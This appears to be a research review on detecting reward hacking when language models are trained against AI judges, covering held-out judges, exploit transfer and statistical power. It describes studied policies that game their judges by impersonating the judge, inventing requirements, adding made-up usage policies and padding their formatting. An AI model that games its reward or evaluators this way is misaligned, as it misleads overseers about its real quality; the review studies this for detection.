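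*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports runs in which the training judge had a known bias, such as favouring certain wording or answers that praise themselves. For each of these biases, on two datasets, the training score kept climbing after a certain step while the score without the bias fell or levelled off. The affected policies also did worse on tests in their own subject than policies trained without the bias. This is direct evidence that exploiting a judge produces this pattern. Two other settings showed no hacking, perhaps because the policies rarely produced the behaviour that earned extra reward.

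### When the judge loses track of the truth

Kenton and colleagues, whose sign of hacking is a falling correlation between the judge's verdicts and the reference answers, measure it with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than guessing. If $TP$ and $FP$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and $TN$ and $FN$ the numbers of wrong and right answers that it rejects, then

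$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}.$$

In an invented example, 70 of 100 answers are right early in training, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 6 of the 30 wrong ones. Later only 60 are right, and the judge accepts 57 of those and 28 of the 40 wrong ones. The share of answers the judge accepts has risen from 69% to 85%, while accuracy has fallen from 70% to 60% and the MCC from 0.69 to 0.34.

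A falling MCC alone is not conclusive, because even an honest policy could become harder to judge as it improves, if its remaining mistakes become subtler. This cannot fully explain the fall in the run that relied on the AI judge alone, because accuracy eventually fell too.

The answers also point to exploitation. The policy began inserting comments impersonating the judge or a critic. About 90% of its answers contained them by the time training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

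Kenton and colleagues also trained the policy in debates, where it played both the solver and a critic who argued against each solution before the same judge ruled. The MCC held steady for much longer than it did without the critic. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, about two points higher, and stayed near that level. Debate training also used a quarter of the learning rate and only half of each batch for writing solutions. This slower training may explain some of the delay, but it less easily explains the higher peak.

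*Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning models, uses a similar correlation, computed between the training reward and the true reward over a moving window of recent answers. It also defines a "regret gap", which is the rise in training reward minus the rise that the true reward would justify. It converts between the two rewards using their relationship during the first tenth of training. This works only if the policy isn't yet hacking at that stage, because any earlier hacking becomes part of the baseline.

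### Comparing rises instead of levels

When the training judge is strict, comparing only the final scores can miss exploitation. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. An AI judge supplied the reward, and rules built into the test environment independently checked the same attempts. They compared three judges over 75 training steps, averaging across three kinds of task. The table's gap is the judged success rate minus the success rate under the rules, in percentage points.

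| Training judge | Rise in judged success | Rise in rule-checked success | Gap at start | Gap at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | +8.2 | +12.4 |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | −7.4 | +17.7 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | −16.9 | −13.9 |

CUAJudge began stricter than the rules and ended far more lenient. Its judged success rate rose 30 points, but the rules did not confirm 25 of them. OS-Themis was stricter than the rules throughout, and only 2.9 points of its rise went unconfirmed. Although judged success rose much more under CUAJudge, agents trained with the two judges did about equally well on tasks outside the training set, at 25.1% for CUAJudge and 25.6% for OS-Themis.

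Before training, Wan and colleagues calibrated SeekJudge on about 1,000 attempts labelled by the same kind of rules that later served as the independent check. Some of its agreement with the rules therefore comes from that calibration, which makes its lead harder to interpret.

The rules are also sometimes wrong. In a separate set of about 1,000 attempts, another AI judge disagreed with rule-based checks on 71, and a person who did not know which verdict was which agreed with the judge on 48 of those. That suggests errors in about 5% of attempts, too few to explain a 25-point gap unless training somehow steered the agent towards cases that the rules get wrong. Errors at that rate could explain the smaller gaps of 2.9 and 4.2 points.

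Lyu and colleagues also measure exploitation as a rise from the first step, so that mistakes the judge was already making do not count as hacking. The held-out gain alone would have been misleading for a different reason in experiments by Gao and colleagues, where a policy with 6 billion parameters gained less true reward than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a better position. The gap between training score and true reward was almost the same for both, so the larger policy's smaller gain was not evidence that it had exploited its judge more.

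### Debaters and consultants

An older experiment used the agreement between two judges to infer what a policy had learned. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to argue for assigned answers to questions about short stories. The judge saw only the passages of the story that the models quoted. Debaters faced an opponent who defended another answer, while consultants argued alone and had to defend a wrong answer half the time.

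Training raised the debaters' win rate under the training judge from 31% to 67%, and raised the share of cases in which consultants persuaded that judge from 36% to about 50%. Arnesen and colleagues then had a second model, which had not been used in training, judge arguments from successive checkpoints. The correlation between win rates under the two judges was 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants.

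They concluded that the debaters had probably learned generally useful ways of arguing, while the consultants had learned features that happened to convince their own judge. They treated poor performance with the held-out judge as a sign of exploitation, whereas someone arguing from a weak model would treat poor performance as evidence against it.

Other results fit their reading. After training, the debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story, and the judge picked the right answer 4 percentage points more often. The consultants quoted 70% less, though that trend was barely significant, and almost everything they quoted in their second speech repeated quotes from their first. Training the consultants did not improve the judge's accuracy.

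The two correlations somewhat exaggerate the difference between the debaters and the consultants. The consultants' win rate moved over a much narrower range than the debaters', so random variation would have lowered their correlation even if both groups had learned equally general skills. A correlation of 0.51 is also consistent with some of the consultants' tricks having worked on both judges.

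## Would an exploit of one judge also fool another?

A low held-out score is evidence against hacking only if policies that hack usually get high held-out scores, which requires their exploits to transfer between judges. The correlations of 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants suggest that transfer varies a lot, and in other experiments it ranged from almost none to nearly complete.

### One held-out judge, two outcomes

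Liu and colleagues found both extremes with a single held-out judge, gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons before it scores. They had it grade about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9 and used the grades to fine-tune much smaller Qwen3 models as training judges. Some learned to output a score immediately. Others first learned to imitate the reasoning gpt-oss-120b had written before each grade (distillation) and were then trained by reinforcement learning to predict its grades. They trained three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) for up to 1,200 steps, and both the training judge and gpt-oss-120b graded the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

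Most policies trained against judges that score immediately eventually reached a training score of 9, the maximum. When gpt-oss-120b scored the same policies, their scores rose for a while and then fell. This happened with training judges of every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, though with larger judges the scores generally peaked higher and fell later.

The policies trained against the distilled reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters also came close to the maximum training score, but this time their scores under gpt-oss-120b rose too. The Llama policy did this with the refusals and invented usage policies described earlier. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 of its answers and found the same strategy throughout. Their prompt already told gpt-oss-120b to mark down answers crafted to win a high score, and adding warnings about this particular trick did not help.

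The trick also worked on a third judge, GPT-4.1, which compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model in the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini. It scored only 39.1% on the hard prompts, which are mostly technical and use a different baseline. That is still high for such a small model, since Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, scored 12.0%. A policy can therefore look weak beside a strong baseline while still benefiting from an exploit.

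A second Llama policy, trained against a reasoning judge that compares pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. Its answers added requirements that the user never stated and then met them. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as genuine and mark down the other answer for ignoring them.

The GPT-4.1 results are only limited evidence that an exploit of one judge will fool another. OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, so the results don't show that these exploits would fool another developer's judge. Also, the policies that started from Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B did less well on Arena-Hard, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the different starting models.

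### Agreement between judges is a poor guide

Exploits might transfer between judges that usually agree. Liu and colleagues measured each training judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on ordinary answers, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 100 is perfect agreement.

| Training judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Policies' final scores under gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, scores at once | 87.8 | Low |
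| 14B, scores at once, given rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| 4B, reasons, not distilled | 85.1 | Low |
| 8B, reasons, not distilled | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasons, distilled | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasons, distilled | 89.3 | High |

The 8B judge trained without distillation and the 4B judge trained with it agreed with gpt-oss-120b equally well, but only policies trained against the 4B judge scored high under gpt-oss-120b. The judge that agreed best with gpt-oss-120b used rubrics gpt-oss-120b had written, but policies trained against it learned exploits specific to that judge. Every judge in the table had learned from gpt-oss-120b's grades, so learning from those grades was not enough to make a policy's high scores transfer to gpt-oss-120b.

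A likely explanation is that training moves a policy towards answers unlike those used to measure the judges' agreement. Two judges can give ordinary answers the same scores for different reasons, and then disagree about strange ones. A judge distilled from another learns some of the original judge's reasons as well as its scores.

Other results from the study fit this explanation. The policies scored worse under gpt-oss-120b when the distilled reasoning was very short, averaging 43 tokens instead of 982. When Liu and colleagues used an ordinary Qwen3-4B as the judge, with no training on gpt-oss-120b's grades or reasoning, its scores rose quickly while those from gpt-oss-120b improved only a little. But even with distillation, the policies' scores under gpt-oss-120b eventually declined when the judge had only 1.7 billion parameters.

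*Preference Leakage* (2025) provides indirect support. It measures how strongly judges favour models trained on text written by the judge itself or a related model. The bias averaged 23.6% when the judge had written the text, 19.3% when the writer was a model derived from the judge, 8.9% when it was a different model in the same series, and 2.8% when it was a model from another series. These results concern favouritism rather than exploitation, but they suggest that direct descent matters more than a shared brand.

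### Do related judges share more exploits?

Researchers can measure transfer by showing a policy's wrong answers to judges that played no part in its training. If a judge accepts a share $F_0$ of the wrong answers from before training and $F_1$ of those from after it, then

$$h = \frac{F_1 - F_0}{1 - F_0}$$

is the rise as a fraction of the largest rise possible. It is 0 if the judge is no easier to fool than before and 1 if it now accepts every wrong answer.

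In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on school math problems. The model wrote several answers to each problem, judged them without seeing the reference answer, and learned to prefer the ones it had accepted. It had to answer without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy near 20%. It went from accepting 72% of its own answers to accepting 94%, but its accuracy didn't improve. Zhou then showed the model's wrong answers to four other judges. The last column applies the formula to the results.

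| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after | $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (training judge) | 65.1% | 90.6% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 0.46 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 0.17 |

The exploit transferred as well to Gemma, which is from another developer, as it did to the larger Qwen judges, but it transferred poorly to Llama. Model family alone therefore doesn't explain the pattern. Gemma was also the most lenient judge to begin with, so general leniency may matter as much as family.

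Wang used the same measure on policies trained against three Qwen2.5 judges, with a small Llama model as the outside judge. Exploits of the weakest judge did not transfer, with $h$ at 0.05 for one policy and −0.18 for the other. Exploits of the two stronger judges partly transferred, with $h$ between 0.07 and 0.36, although the automatic check had misread some correct answers and counted them as wrong. Perhaps a weak judge misses mistakes that most other judges would catch, while a strong judge misses only those that are hard for any judge to see. However, Wang found that arithmetic slips were no more common under the weaker judges, so the reason remains unclear.

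Training against several judges at once made the exploits more general in Zhou's experiments. When the reward required approval from all three families, a held-out Qwen3-14B judge went from accepting 56% of the wrong answers to accepting 85%. A policy that has to satisfy three judges is pushed towards errors they share, and a fourth judge may well make the same errors. A low score from a held-out judge is therefore better evidence against hacking after training on a varied panel than after training on a single judge.

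The same limit applies to reward models. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that optimising for one reward model did not necessarily raise the score from another trained on the same data. Combining several models reduced hacking, and did so more when the models came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning, which suggests that models with the same pretraining share more flaws. Combining models could not remove the flaws that all of them shared. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that adding reward models averages away their independent errors but still leaves the policy optimised for any bias they share.

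### How much judges' ordinary mistakes overlap

Many more studies compare judges on fixed sets of answers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two styles of prompt each. The average correlation between two judges' errors was $\bar\rho = 0.206$. The number of independent judges that would carry the same information is

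$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho} = \frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.206} \approx 3.5.$$

Sharing a prompt style made no difference to the correlation between two judges' mistakes. Sharing a model family lowered the correlation slightly on one dataset and raised it on another. The judges' ability was a better predictor than either. Leading commercial models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models, while the correlation between a commercial model and an open-weight one averaged 0.07. Choosing a held-out judge from a different company therefore doesn't guarantee that it makes different mistakes.

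Changing the type of judge may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that language models and decision models, another kind of judge, make correlated errors. Possible causes include reading criteria too literally and giving top marks too rarely, but the paper's data cannot separate them.

A held-out judge can also overrate a policy that has learned no exploit. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, particularly those from the same provider or family, because the judge and the model give the same wrong answers.

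All these figures describe mistakes on answers that nobody had optimised against a judge. Liu and colleagues found that agreement on ordinary answers did not predict transfer, so the figures are better for ruling out the assumption that two judges are independent than for predicting whether a particular exploit will transfer.

### Length and formatting

Exploits that involve an answer's form are good candidates for transfer because they don't depend on the question. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes one that was found by accident. Su trained four language models with four mixtures of rewards each, for 16 runs. In one, Qwen3-4B trained only on questions from the HotpotQA dataset, and GPT-4o graded its answers against reference answers. Su also tested the model on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions kept out of training. The share of SimpleQA answers that GPT-4o accepted began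 to climb around step 400, rising from about 5% to about 95% within a few hundred steps.

The policy had learned to write longer answers with headings, bullet points and made-up background sections, but it had not learned the facts. In a sample of 150 answers from the end of training, only 6.7% contained the reference answer, compared with 8.0% for the untrained model. GPT-4o accepted 31.3% of the sample, and 85% of the answers it accepted did not contain the reference answer. Su doesn't explain why the acceptance rate was so much lower in this sample than on the training curve.

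To confirm that formatting was responsible, Su had GPT-4o restructure answers from models that had not hacked, without changing their content. GPT-4o's acceptance rate for these answers rose by 7 to 13 percentage points, so any policy could have found this bias.

GPT-4o graded both training and evaluation in Su's test, and only the questions were new. The run therefore shows that an exploit can carry over to new questions, but it doesn't show that the exploit would fool a different judge. Still, other judges seem to reward similar features. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the second Llama policy scores 86.2% on Arena-Hard's hard prompts with the optional correction for length and formatting, and 97.2% without it.

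Exploits that depend on a particular answer are less likely to fool another judge. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer factual questions or say that they didn't know. On the training questions, judges accepted wrong answers from policies trained against them 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was only 3 points, because the policies had mostly memorised individual wrong answers that their own judge happened to accept. When a judge rewarded long answers, however, the policies gave long answers to new questions too, in all eight runs.

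Even if two judges share a bias, it may be too weak in the second judge for the exploit to work. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their weak and strong training judges made the same kinds of grading mistakes in nearly the same proportions, but the weak judge gave undeserved credit about seven times as often as the strong one.

An exploit that fools one judge can fail almost completely against a judge that works differently. Zhou found that a judge told to check the solution for itself still accepted 72% of the wrong answers from trained policies. When the same model had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, it accepted 1.2%. Policies that have learned to fool judges that only read the answer are likely to score badly with a judge that writes its own answer first, so a low score from that judge is no evidence that a policy hasn't learned to fool the others.

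### Exploits can arrive late and suddenly

A low score from a held-out judge is evidence only about the checkpoint that was scored, even if an exploit would fool that judge. In Liu and colleagues' runs with distilled reasoning judges, the scores under gpt-oss-120b rose slowly until about step 700 to 1,000 and then much faster. Su's policy stayed near its starting score for 400 steps. A researcher who stopped any of these runs before the score rose sharply would have seen an unremarkable policy, but could not have concluded from it that the training setup was safe from hacking.

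Other experiments show similar timing. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, models began exploiting the planted biases between steps 68 and 478. In five of the six runs where this happened, use of the shortcut then grew by at least 40% within 100 steps. Chance also affects whether hacking starts. When Zhou repeated the self-training experiment with a Gemma policy and five random seeds, hacking occurred in three of the five runs.

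The increase is sudden because training can strengthen an exploit only when the policy produces it. A rare exploit therefore gets little reinforcement at first, and more as it becomes common. In Lyu and colleagues' main experiments, each exploit that took hold had been rewarded in 234 to 804 answers before the increase was large enough to count.

A simple model shows the shape of the curve. Suppose that the exploit appears in a share $p_t$ of answers at step $t$, and that training raises its log-odds by a constant amount $c$ per step:

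$$\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + ct.$$

If the exploit starts in 0.1% of answers and $c$ is 0.01, it appears in 2% of answers at step 300, 5% at step 400, 52% at step 700 and 89% at step 900. At step 300, training has already made the exploit 20 times as common, but a test of 150 answers would contain only about three exploits, too few to affect the average noticeably.

### What a low score can exclude

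A low held-out score can show that the policy at that checkpoint was probably not regularly using an exploit that also fools the held-out judge. It cannot rule out an exploit that fools only the training judge, or one still too rare to affect the average.

How a low held-out score changes the probability of hacking depends on the choice of held-out judge. If the two judges are so alike that 90% of exploits transfer, and the other numbers from the worked example stay the same, a low held-out score reduces the probability from 50% to 27%, or from 62% to 58% if the training score is known to have risen. If the judges are so different that only 20% of exploits transfer, the same score raises the probability from 50% to 59%, or from 62% to 84% if the training score is known to have risen.

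If the held-out judge is similar to the training judge, most exploits of the training judge would earn a high score from it too. A low score is therefore stronger evidence against hacking than it would be from a less similar judge, but a high score is weaker evidence that the policy has improved.

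## Could the judge or the measurement be responsible for the low score?

A policy can improve and still get a low held-out score. The held-out judge may be strict, may grade something other than what training rewarded, or may penalise a format that the policy picked up in training. The program that extracts the final answers may miss some of them, and a short test may give a low score by chance.

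### Strictness

A judge's strictness depends partly on its prompt. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) reports that when the example verdicts in a judge's prompt were mostly acceptances, the judge's acceptance rate was 20 to 30 percentage points above the human consensus. When the examples were skewed equally far towards rejection, the acceptance rate stayed close to the consensus. Two copies of the same model with different prompts could therefore give the same untrained policy acceptance rates 20 points apart.

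Comparing each score with the same judge's score for the untrained policy removes this problem. If $Q_t$ is the policy's true quality at step $t$ and the judge has a constant bias $b$, the held-out score is $H_t = Q_t + b$, and the bias cancels out of any change:

$$H_t - H_0 = Q_t - Q_0.$$

A constant bias in either judge can't make one score fall while the other rises, so Yang and colleagues look for diverging scores and don't interpret the size of the gap between them.

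Yes-or-no verdicts complicate this slightly. Suppose a share $p$ of the answers is right, and the judge accepts a share $a$ of the right answers and a share $f$ of the wrong ones. It then accepts

$$q = f + (a - f)\,p$$

of all answers. If $a$ and $f$ stay fixed, $q$ moves in the same direction as $p$ but by less. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, tested three AI judges on coding tasks and found typical values of $a - f$ between 0.19 and 0.38. With such judges, a real gain of 10 points would look like a gain of 2 to 4 points, which a researcher could easily mistake for no improvement. It would not look like a decline.

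### Biases that grow during training

The argument fails if the judge's error rates change as the policy changes. Suppose training raises the share of right answers from 40% to 50%, and the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Its acceptance rate should rise from 48% to 55%. But if the policy also adopts a format that makes the judge accept only 70% of right answers, the acceptance rate falls to 45%.

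The held-out score can fall even if the judge's rule stays the same. If a judge deducts one point for every 100 words, and training lengthens the average answer from 300 words to 1,000, the deduction grows from 3 points to 10. The score then falls by 7 points even if the content is just as good.

Li found a real case while comparing two customer-service agents, one running Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other GPT-4o. Claude succeeded in 71% of retail attempts and GPT-4o in 62%, where success meant leaving the shop's database in the right state. GPT-6 Sol, one of four AI judges, put GPT-4o ahead by 17.8 points. The written rules told agents not to use a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, and GPT-4o broke it in fewer than half of its successful ones. The database check did not test for violations. When GPT-6 Sol rejected successful conversations,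 it mentioned the rule in about a third of Claude's and none of GPT-4o's.

These were two different models, but training could produce the same pattern. A policy rewarded only for the final database state could get better at reaching that state while breaking the rule more often. Whether the judge should mark the policy down for this depends on whether the shop cares about the rule.

Judges' errors can also favour the better model. Li compared 35 agents on the coding tasks and found that the judges accepted failed work from the stronger half 21 to 26 points more often than failed work from the weaker half on the same tasks. If the same happened during training, the held-out score would overstate a policy's improvement, so this kind of error can't explain a decline.

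Researchers also cannot safely correct later scores with error rates measured early in training. When Li used each older agent's error rates to correct its successor's score, the average error of the comparison rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Checking a fresh sample of answers from both checkpoints against ground truth is safer.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their argument doesn't cover a judge whose errors depend on the policy, so they also looked at the answers. Late in training, the answers were largely repeated headings and placeholder lists, so much of the decline was probably real. On science questions, though, every late answer hit the length limit, so some of the lost credit may be for points the answers never reached.

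*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) defines scoring bias as a systematic difference between the scores of two inputs that differ only in surface features. To test for this more directly, researchers could rewrite late answers in the style of early ones, keep the content, and have the held-out judge grade them again. If the score recovers, the judge was penalising the style. The researchers would have to check that the rewriting did not repair or remove any content.

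A stronger judge reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured how strongly harmless padding swayed judges. The effect fell from 0.547 for a small Qwen model to about 0.13 for the much more capable MiniMax models.

A judge that penalises the trained format can make a low score uninformative. The worked example assumed that 15% of real improvements get a low held-out score. If the figure were 50%, then among policies whose training score rose, 52% of those that hacked would get a low held-out score, compared with 53% of those that did not, counting the few failed runs. Because the two rates are nearly equal, a low score would leave the probability of hacking at about 62%, the same as after the rise alone, instead of raising it to 81% as in the worked example.

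### With the rubric or without it?

The choice of held-out judge also determines what counts as a good answer. Mahmoud and colleagues used three leading models to grade answers from the untrained model and from the medical policy they had trained against their strong judge. The three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they applied the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they compared the answers without a rubric.

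Without the rubric, the judges rated the answers from 1 to 7 as follows.

| | Untrained model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics caused this. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and less than 9% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. The policy came to satisfy far more of the criteria for including something, but slightly fewer of the criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted content.

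The judges without a rubric weren't neutral either, because their prompt asked them to score conciseness and pay special attention to factual errors. It also told them to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The scale for factual correctness counted errors, so a long answer could score lower than a short one even if the same share of its claims were wrong. Some of the fall in the factual correctness score may therefore be due to length. But a patient who reads more false claims is still worse off, so the lower score isn't simply a mistake.

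The disagreement was smaller on HealthBench, where the criteria are more balanced. The overall rating given without a rubric fell by 0.24 points there, compared with 1.02 on the original prompts.

To find out whether a policy exploited the training judge's mistakes in applying a rubric, a researcher should use a held-out judge that applies the same rubric more accurately, as the panel did when it measured the exploitation rate. If the question is whether the policy exploited gaps in the rubric itself, the researcher should use a held-out judge that grades without a rubric.

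Reward hacking, as defined at the start, includes exploiting both the judge's mistakes and flaws in the rubric, because the rubric is part of the scoring. A low score from a judge without a rubric therefore doesn't show that the training judge made mistakes. Nor does a high score from a judge with the rubric show that the answers got better. In this run, one researcher could have reported that both the training and held-out scores rose, and another that the held-out score fell for the same policy, depending on whether the held-out judge had the rubric.

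Some of the loss seems to come from the training judge. When rated without a rubric, the medical policy's overall score fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. For science, the falls were 1.65 and 0.31. (These figures come from one of the three judges, so they differ slightly from the table.) The rubric probably accounts for much of the loss that remained with the strong judge.

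### Extracting and sampling the answers

Checking answers against ground truth doesn't avoid these problems, because a program still has to find the final answer in the text. In a small 2026 study, a researcher trained a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters on 100 school math problems, prompting it to put its final answer between tags. The researcher tried several rewards and compared three ways of finding the answer: accepting the right number anywhere in the text, taking the last number, and reading only what was inside the tags.

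Whether training seemed to have worked depended on the measurement:

- When the reward was for using the tags, tag use rose from 44% to 100%, but accuracy measured by the last number fell from 23% to 2.5%. The run was a success by its own reward and a failure at math.
- When the reward was for having the right number anywhere, accuracy measured by the last number rose from 26% to 34%. But tag use fell from 39% to 6%, so a test that read only tagged answers could have credited at most 6% of them.
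- When the reward was for the last number, accuracy rose from 26.5% to 32.5% with the last number as the measure and answers sampled at random from the model's probabilities. When the model always chose its most probable next word, and another language model identified the final answers, the trained policy got 32% right and the untrained model 46%.

The second run shows most clearly how a held-out test can make an improving policy look weak. The apparent reversal in the third run is less certain because the final test had only 50 problems. The untrained model solved 23 and the trained policy 16, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researcher also trained each version only once, and such a small model may not behave like a larger one.

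The extraction method can change a model's score even without any training. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, changed only the rule for finding the answer in identical model output, and this raised one model's accuracy on the same kind of problems from 23.2% to 56.6%. Anyone comparing checkpoints should therefore count the answers that the program failed to read at each one, since a rise in that number can look like a fall in ability.

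### How large a change can the test detect?

Even a perfect judge gives a noisy score on a limited number of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from all those that the test could have asked. If a policy answers a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At 33% accuracy on 200 problems, the standard error is 3.3 points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 40%. A comparison between two checkpoints is noisier because both scores vary. If each checkpoint answers its own sample of 200 problems, the standard error of the difference is 4.7 points. The true difference must then be about 13 points, or 2.8 standard errors, to give an 80% chance of finding a significant difference at the usual 5% threshold.

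Paired comparison does better by giving both checkpoints the same problems. Problems that both get right, or both get wrong, then add nothing to the difference. If the checkpoints disagree on a share $d$ of the problems and the overall change is small, the standard error of the difference is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

The table shows the smallest difference that a test has an 80% chance of detecting when accuracy is around 33%. The last column assumes that the two checkpoints disagree on 20% of the problems.

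| Problems | Standard error of one score | Detectable difference, separate samples | Detectable difference, same problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.6 points | 26 points | 18 points |
| 200 | 3.3 points | 13 points | 9 points |
| 1,000 | 1.5 points | 6 points | 4 points |
| 2,000 | 1.1 points | 4 points | 3 points |

Sampling several answers to each question also helps. In an example by Miller with 198 questions, taking ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Counting the ten answers as ten separate questions would make the standard error look too small. Such mistakes seem common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

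Measuring a decline from the highest score adds another bias, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high. If a policy's true score never changed and each measurement had a random error of about one point, the highest of 30 measurements would be about two points too high on average. Yang and colleagues measured their policies about 30 times. Between steps 400 and 600, their medical policy averaged 3 points below its peak. This bias may account for part of that decline, but it can't account for the fall of about 22 points on science questions.

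### Several runs

Testing a trained policy on more questions makes its score more precise, but it doesn't show how much the result would change if the researchers trained the policy again. The same training recipe can produce different policies because some choices during training are random, such as the order of the prompts and which answers are sampled. Researchers usually measure this variation by repeating the training with different random seeds.

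Yang and colleagues propose a remedy for hacking called Rubric Dropout, which removes a random part of the rubric from the reward at each training step so that a trick aimed at one criterion doesn't earn credit every time. Removing half the criteria raised the late-training held-out score of their 8-billion-parameter policy from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions. The peak scores changed much less, which suggests that the method mainly limits the later decline.

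For a 4-billion-parameter policy on medical questions, the method appeared to raise the held-out score from 23.2% with ordinary training to 26.2%. But a second run of the same recipe scored 23.1%. With only one run, a researcher could have concluded either that the method worked or that it did nothing. If runs typically differ by that much, reliably detecting a 3-point difference would take roughly nine runs of each recipe, although two runs give only a crude estimate of the variation.

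Likewise, a single weak policy's low score may be accurate for that policy but provide little evidence about whether the training setup tends to produce hacking. Rubric Dropout led to improvements across several model sizes and both subjects, which together are better evidence than any one of them, but Yang and colleagues trained nearly every version only once.

### When "no significant change" means "no change"

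If a researcher finds no significant change in the held-out score, training may still have changed the policy, because the sample may be too small to detect the change. With 200 problems in each of two separate samples, the researcher would miss a true fall of 5 points about four times in five. Altman and Bland describe the same problem in clinical trials.

As Singh explains, showing that two models are equivalent takes a different test. The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest change that would be too small to matter. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule out both a fall and a rise larger than the margin. At the usual 5% threshold, the models pass if the whole 90% confidence interval for the change lies within the margin.

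Suppose a policy solves 66 of 200 problems before training and 64 afterwards, having gained 19 and lost 21. The change is −1 point, with a 90% confidence interval from about −6.2 to +4.2 points. This is far from significant, but the policy also fails an equivalence test with a margin of 3 points. If training changed nothing, the researcher would need about 1,900 problems for an 80% chance of passing that test, assuming the same rate of disagreement. With a margin of 5 points, about 700 would be enough.

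A change can also be significant and still fall within the margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, used a margin of 10 points to compare models' scores in the two languages. All 12 models passed the equivalence test, although four had significant differences of up to 4.8 points. Whether such a difference matters depends on the purpose, so researchers should choose the margin before they see the results. Singh examined 16 claims of equivalence about compressed models, and none had a margin stated in advance.

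Passing the test shows only that the average stayed about the same. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals, and in 145 of them the two accuracies were identical. In 128 of those 145, the two models got different questions right. A policy can likewise get better at some problems and worse at others while its average stays flat. A researcher who wants to show that training changed nothing therefore also has to compare the answers on each problem.

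## Did the model lack the skill or the opportunity to exploit its reward?

Even when a low held-out score is accurate, failed training can explain both the score and the lack of hacking. The run is then weak evidence about whether a longer run or a stronger model would exploit the same judge.

### Why training can leave a policy unchanged

The run may be too short for hacking to appear. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on tests with known loopholes, and it didn't hack regularly until about step 164. Its performance on the complete tests peaked around step 100, so a model from a short run can look both capable and free of hacking.

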